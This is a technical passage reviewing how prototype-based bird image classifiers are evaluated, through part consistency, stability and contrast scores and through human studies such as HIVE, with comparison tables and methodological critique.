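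OPAL is a useful test case for contrast scores because any two of its prototypes, whether from the same class or different classes, have a cosine distance of exactly 1 before the model is trained on any images. This distance therefore doesn't show whether the prototypes pick out different and recognisable parts of a bird. Checking that requires part labels.

### Consistency, stability and purity

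The bird dataset CUB200 marks 15 parts, such as the back, breast, eye and leg, with a point in each photograph. Huang and colleagues use these points to compute consistency, the share of prototypes that keep landing on the same part:

1. Find the place in the photograph where the prototype matches best and centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on it.
2. Note which of the 15 parts lie inside the box.
3. Do this for every test photograph of the prototype's species, and compute for each part the share of boxes that contain it.
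4. Count the prototype as consistent if the highest of these shares is at least 0.8.

Suppose a species has 30 test photographs. If a prototype's box contains the eye in 26 of them, its highest share is 0.87 and the prototype is consistent. If another prototype's box contains the wing in 14, the belly in 10 and a foot in 6, its highest share is 0.47 and it is not consistent. A model with only these two prototypes would have a consistency of 50%.

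The box makes the test rather lenient. It covers about a tenth of a photograph scaled to the usual 224 by 224 pixels. A prototype could shift between beak and crown and still pass, as long as the eye stayed inside the box. The measure also ignores redundancy, so ten prototypes that all land on the same head would have perfect consistency.

Stability measures whether noise moves a prototype to a different part. Huang and colleagues add random noise to each test photograph and check whether the box still contains exactly the same set of parts. The score is the share of photographs in which it does, averaged over prototypes. This is stricter than consistency in that a small shift that loses a single part at the edge of the box counts as a failure. But it is more lenient with a prototype that always lands on the sky, which scores as perfectly stable because its box contains no parts before or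 after the noise.

PIPNet's developers used purity, which resembles consistency but is computed from only the ten training images closest to a prototype. If all ten patches show a wing, purity is 1, even if the prototype matches feet and branches less strongly in hundreds of other images. Chen and colleagues' albatross heads also come from the nearest patches, which are the most likely to show the same part. They are therefore compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that only 15% to 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes are consistent, depending on the encoder.

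### Current figures on birds

The table combines two sets of CUB200 results, given in percent. Huang and colleagues measured the first six models with a ResNet-152 encoder, and Carretero and colleagues report the other four.

| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 44.2 | 53.5 |
| TesNet | 48.6 | 60.0 |
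| Huang and colleagues' model | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| PIPNet | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

Carretero and colleagues describe OPAL as second-best on both measures, but it ranks second on consistency only because their comparison omits Huang and colleagues' model. OPAL's lead over PIPNet, 50.5 against 49.8, is also too small to matter when changing the encoder alone can move ProtoPNet's consistency by 16 points. LucidPPN has the highest consistency, but it relies on a separate network to find object parts during training, while the other models have to discover them on their own.

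Half of OPAL's prototypes still fail the test, although their distances from one another are perfect by design. When Carretero and colleagues removed the competition between prototypes and the rule that each prototype counts only its single best match, consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1. The prototypes were the same fixed axes in both versions, so any score based on the distances between them would have been the same too.

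Accuracy also barely changed, falling from 85.6% to 85.0%. Huang and colleagues found that, across their models, higher accuracy generally went with higher consistency, and that ProtoPNet becomes more consistent as it trains. But the OPAL result shows that two models with nearly equal accuracy can differ considerably in where their prototypes land.

Spreading the prototypes apart may still help. With ResNet-34, Huang and colleagues raised ProtoPNet's consistency from 15.1 to 52.9 by using a different similarity function, new training settings and a loss that pushes prototypes of the same species towards right angles to each other. Adding their two new components raised it to 70.6. The loss directly increases the within-class distance that QuanProto measures, but it's unclear how much the loss contributed to the rise to 52.9, which reflects all three changes.

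### Exact part labels in FunnyBirds

The CUB200 measures need a box of arbitrary size because CUB200 marks each bird part with a point, which doesn't show where the part ends. FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, has exact outlines for five parts: beak, eye, foot, tail and wing. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) adapted consistency and stability to FunnyBirds in *Tell me why*. They count a part as belonging to a prototype if the prototype's activation, multiplied by its importance for the predicted class, exceeds 0.1 anywhere inside the part's outline.

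The researchers compared three existing models with their own, ProtoFM, which trains a small prototype layer on top of a large vision model and leaves that model unchanged. ST-ProtoPNet, by Wang and colleagues, combines support and trivial prototypes. Contrastivity here means that the explanation picks out the parts that actually distinguish the classes. These parts are known because the birds are artificial.

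| Model | Consistency | Stability | Contrastivity | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6 |

PIPNet's row shows the risk of relying on consistency alone. It classified 99% of the birds correctly and each of its prototypes always matched the same part, but the explanations failed to highlight the parts that distinguish the classes. A user would see a recognisable wing, for example, and might never learn that the classes differ in their beaks.

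ProtoViT has the opposite profile, scoring zero on consistency but doing well on stability. Turbé and colleagues attribute this to prototypes that land on different parts in different images, but the threshold may also have contributed. When a prediction draws on 504 prototypes, each may have so little importance that its weighted activation never reaches 0.1, even on a part that it matches every time. Such a prototype would be assigned no parts, so it would fail on consistency and pass on stability. Recomputing the scores without the importance weights would show how far the threshold explains the zero consistency score.

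Turbé and colleagues also checked ProtoFM by eye on photographs of real birds. For each of its 77 prototypes, they drew 50 random images in which the prototype contributed to the prediction and sorted them by what the prototype seemed to show. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fell into its most common category, and 17 prototypes were fully consistent. Random images are a better sample than the ten closest ones. They also found a prototype that responded to writing in the picture, such as a photographer's signature, which no list of bird parts would have included.

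### Different places in one image, different parts across images

In Schlinge and colleagues' results for CUB200, PIPNet combined its near-perfect location contrast with low part consistency, only slightly better than that of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. The two results don't conflict, because location contrast compares different prototypes in one image and consistency follows one prototype across many. Here is how two prototypes could behave in three photographs:

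| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | head | wing | tail |
| Prototype 2 | wing | tail | head |

The prototypes never overlap, so their location contrast is perfect. But each prototype falls on any given part in only one of the three photographs, so a user who learned from the first photograph that prototype 1 means "head" would be wrong about the other two.

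Schlinge and colleagues concluded from the contrast scores that PIPNet had learned prototypes with distinct meanings. Their consistency results weaken this conclusion, and they also observed that a prototype that seems coherent in one image typically corresponds to several concepts across the test set.

However, how low the consistency is depends on how it is defined. QuanProto draws a box around the most strongly highlighted 5% of pixels, counts how often each part falls inside it across the test set, normalises the counts and averages them over the parts. The description doesn't specify which parts the average includes. If it includes all 15, a prototype whose box always contains exactly one part, the same one each time, scores 1/15, while one whose box always contains the whole bird scores 1. If it includes only parts that have fallen inside the box at least once, the first prototype scores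 1, as it should, but its score would roughly halve if a second part fell inside the box even once. Either version would give low scores to nearly any prototype.

About half of PIPNet's prototypes on CUB200 are consistent by Huang and colleagues' definition, a higher share than for most of its rivals. Schlinge and colleagues ran PIPNet on a 7 by 7 grid, whereas its developers used 28 by 28. Each cell therefore covers 16 times the area, which may blur neighbouring parts together. PIPNet's prototypes are probably more consistent than ProtoPNet's, but far less consistent than its location contrast suggests.

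On NICO and AWA2, the two datasets of animal photographs, PIPNet also tended to focus on the background. Location contrast can't detect this, because a prototype on the grass and another on the sky are in different places. The evidence for the background focus is a set of example pictures, since Schlinge and colleagues had no object outlines or part labels for these datasets. It should be treated with caution, because PIPNet still had the highest accuracy on NICO, 91.4%, even though the test photographs have unfamiliar backgrounds. Either the background prototypes had little effect on its decisions, or the examples weren't typical.

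### What people make of prototypes

Part labels capture only the similarities that someone thought to annotate. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations from four methods on people, in 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited online. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use prototypes, which ProtoTree arranges in a decision tree. GradCAM and BagNet colour the regions of an image that matter for the decision.

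In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree's explanations, they accepted 66.0% and 62.8%, so these explanations hardly helped them spot mistakes.

The distinction task makes it harder to simply go along with the model. Participants saw four possible predictions for one bird, each with its explanation but without the species' name, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On photographs that the models had classified correctly, the results were:

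| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GradCAM | 71.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% |
| BagNet | 45.6% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% |

Prototypes therefore conveyed some information, but less than GradCAM's simple heatmaps. Even with GradCAM, participants found the right species only 26.4% of the time when the model had made a mistake. Kim and colleagues didn't run that condition for the prototype models.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matched part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, neither statistically significant. The reported p-values imply only about ten data points for each, so the ProtoPNet results are weak evidence either way. The ProtoTree result is stronger evidence that latent similarity differs from perceived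 similarity.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of HIVE's design. HIVE tested only two prototype models on one dataset. Participants gave fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people don't agree on what each grade means. The prototypes were grouped by class and shown without their activation values, so participants didn't follow the model's actual reasoning. The prototypes were also marked with rectangles, which can include part of a bird when the model is responding to the background beside it.

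The objection to ratings applies to the similarity correlations but hardly to the distinction task, where participants chose one of four options. The objection about hidden values is stronger. Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical detail because the full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot studies. For ProtoTree, which has 511 decision nodes, participants made only the last two decisions themselves. The results therefore describe simplified explanations, which may be easier to follow than the real ones.

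Davoodi and colleagues asked whether people can recognise what a prototype shows, whether it resembles the matched region of a new image, and whether the decision as a whole makes sense. They trained six part-prototype models on images of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They used ACE, which finds visual concepts by clustering image segments, as a baseline. For the first question, each participant saw ten pairs of prototypes from different methods and picked the better one in each. Two of the pairs were controls to catch careless answers. The researchers outlined the region where activation exceeded 70% instead of marking it with a rectangle.

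Choosing between two pictures is easier than grading one, and it gives a ranking that doesn't depend on how strict each participant is. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best method is good enough. Participants who judge prototypes one pair at a time also can't tell that a model has ten copies of the same good prototype, or that it has no prototype for a whole group of cases. Only HIVE's distinction task measures whether explanations help someone reach the right answer.

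### Automatic scores as a filter

In HIVE, Kim and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements for GradCAM but not for prototypes. They found that three scores of how well a heatmap covers the object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the agreement task and no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction task. Neither Monke and colleagues nor Schlinge and colleagues tested their scores against human performance, so it is an open question whether a better silhouette, coverage or contrast score predicts a more useful explanation.

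Monke and colleagues intend their scores only to screen models before a user study. This is a good defence of the correctness score, because an explanation is faulty, whatever people think of it, if the input and its decoded prototype get different labels. It is a good defence of the silhouette and contrast scores only if models that score low on them would also do badly with people. Otherwise, screening discards good models, and nobody notices because those models never reach the user study.

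Checking this would require testing some low-scoring models on people as well. About 30 models would give a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a score and human performance, and Monke and colleagues have already scored 54. Participants in HIVE's ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average and were paid $12 an hour, so 50 participants cost about $136, and 30 such studies would cost about $4,000. Kim and colleagues say the real obstacle is the time and skill needed to design a study, and they have published their materials to reduce it. Those materials show photographs, so a study of heartbeats would need a new interface and, ideally, cardiologists.
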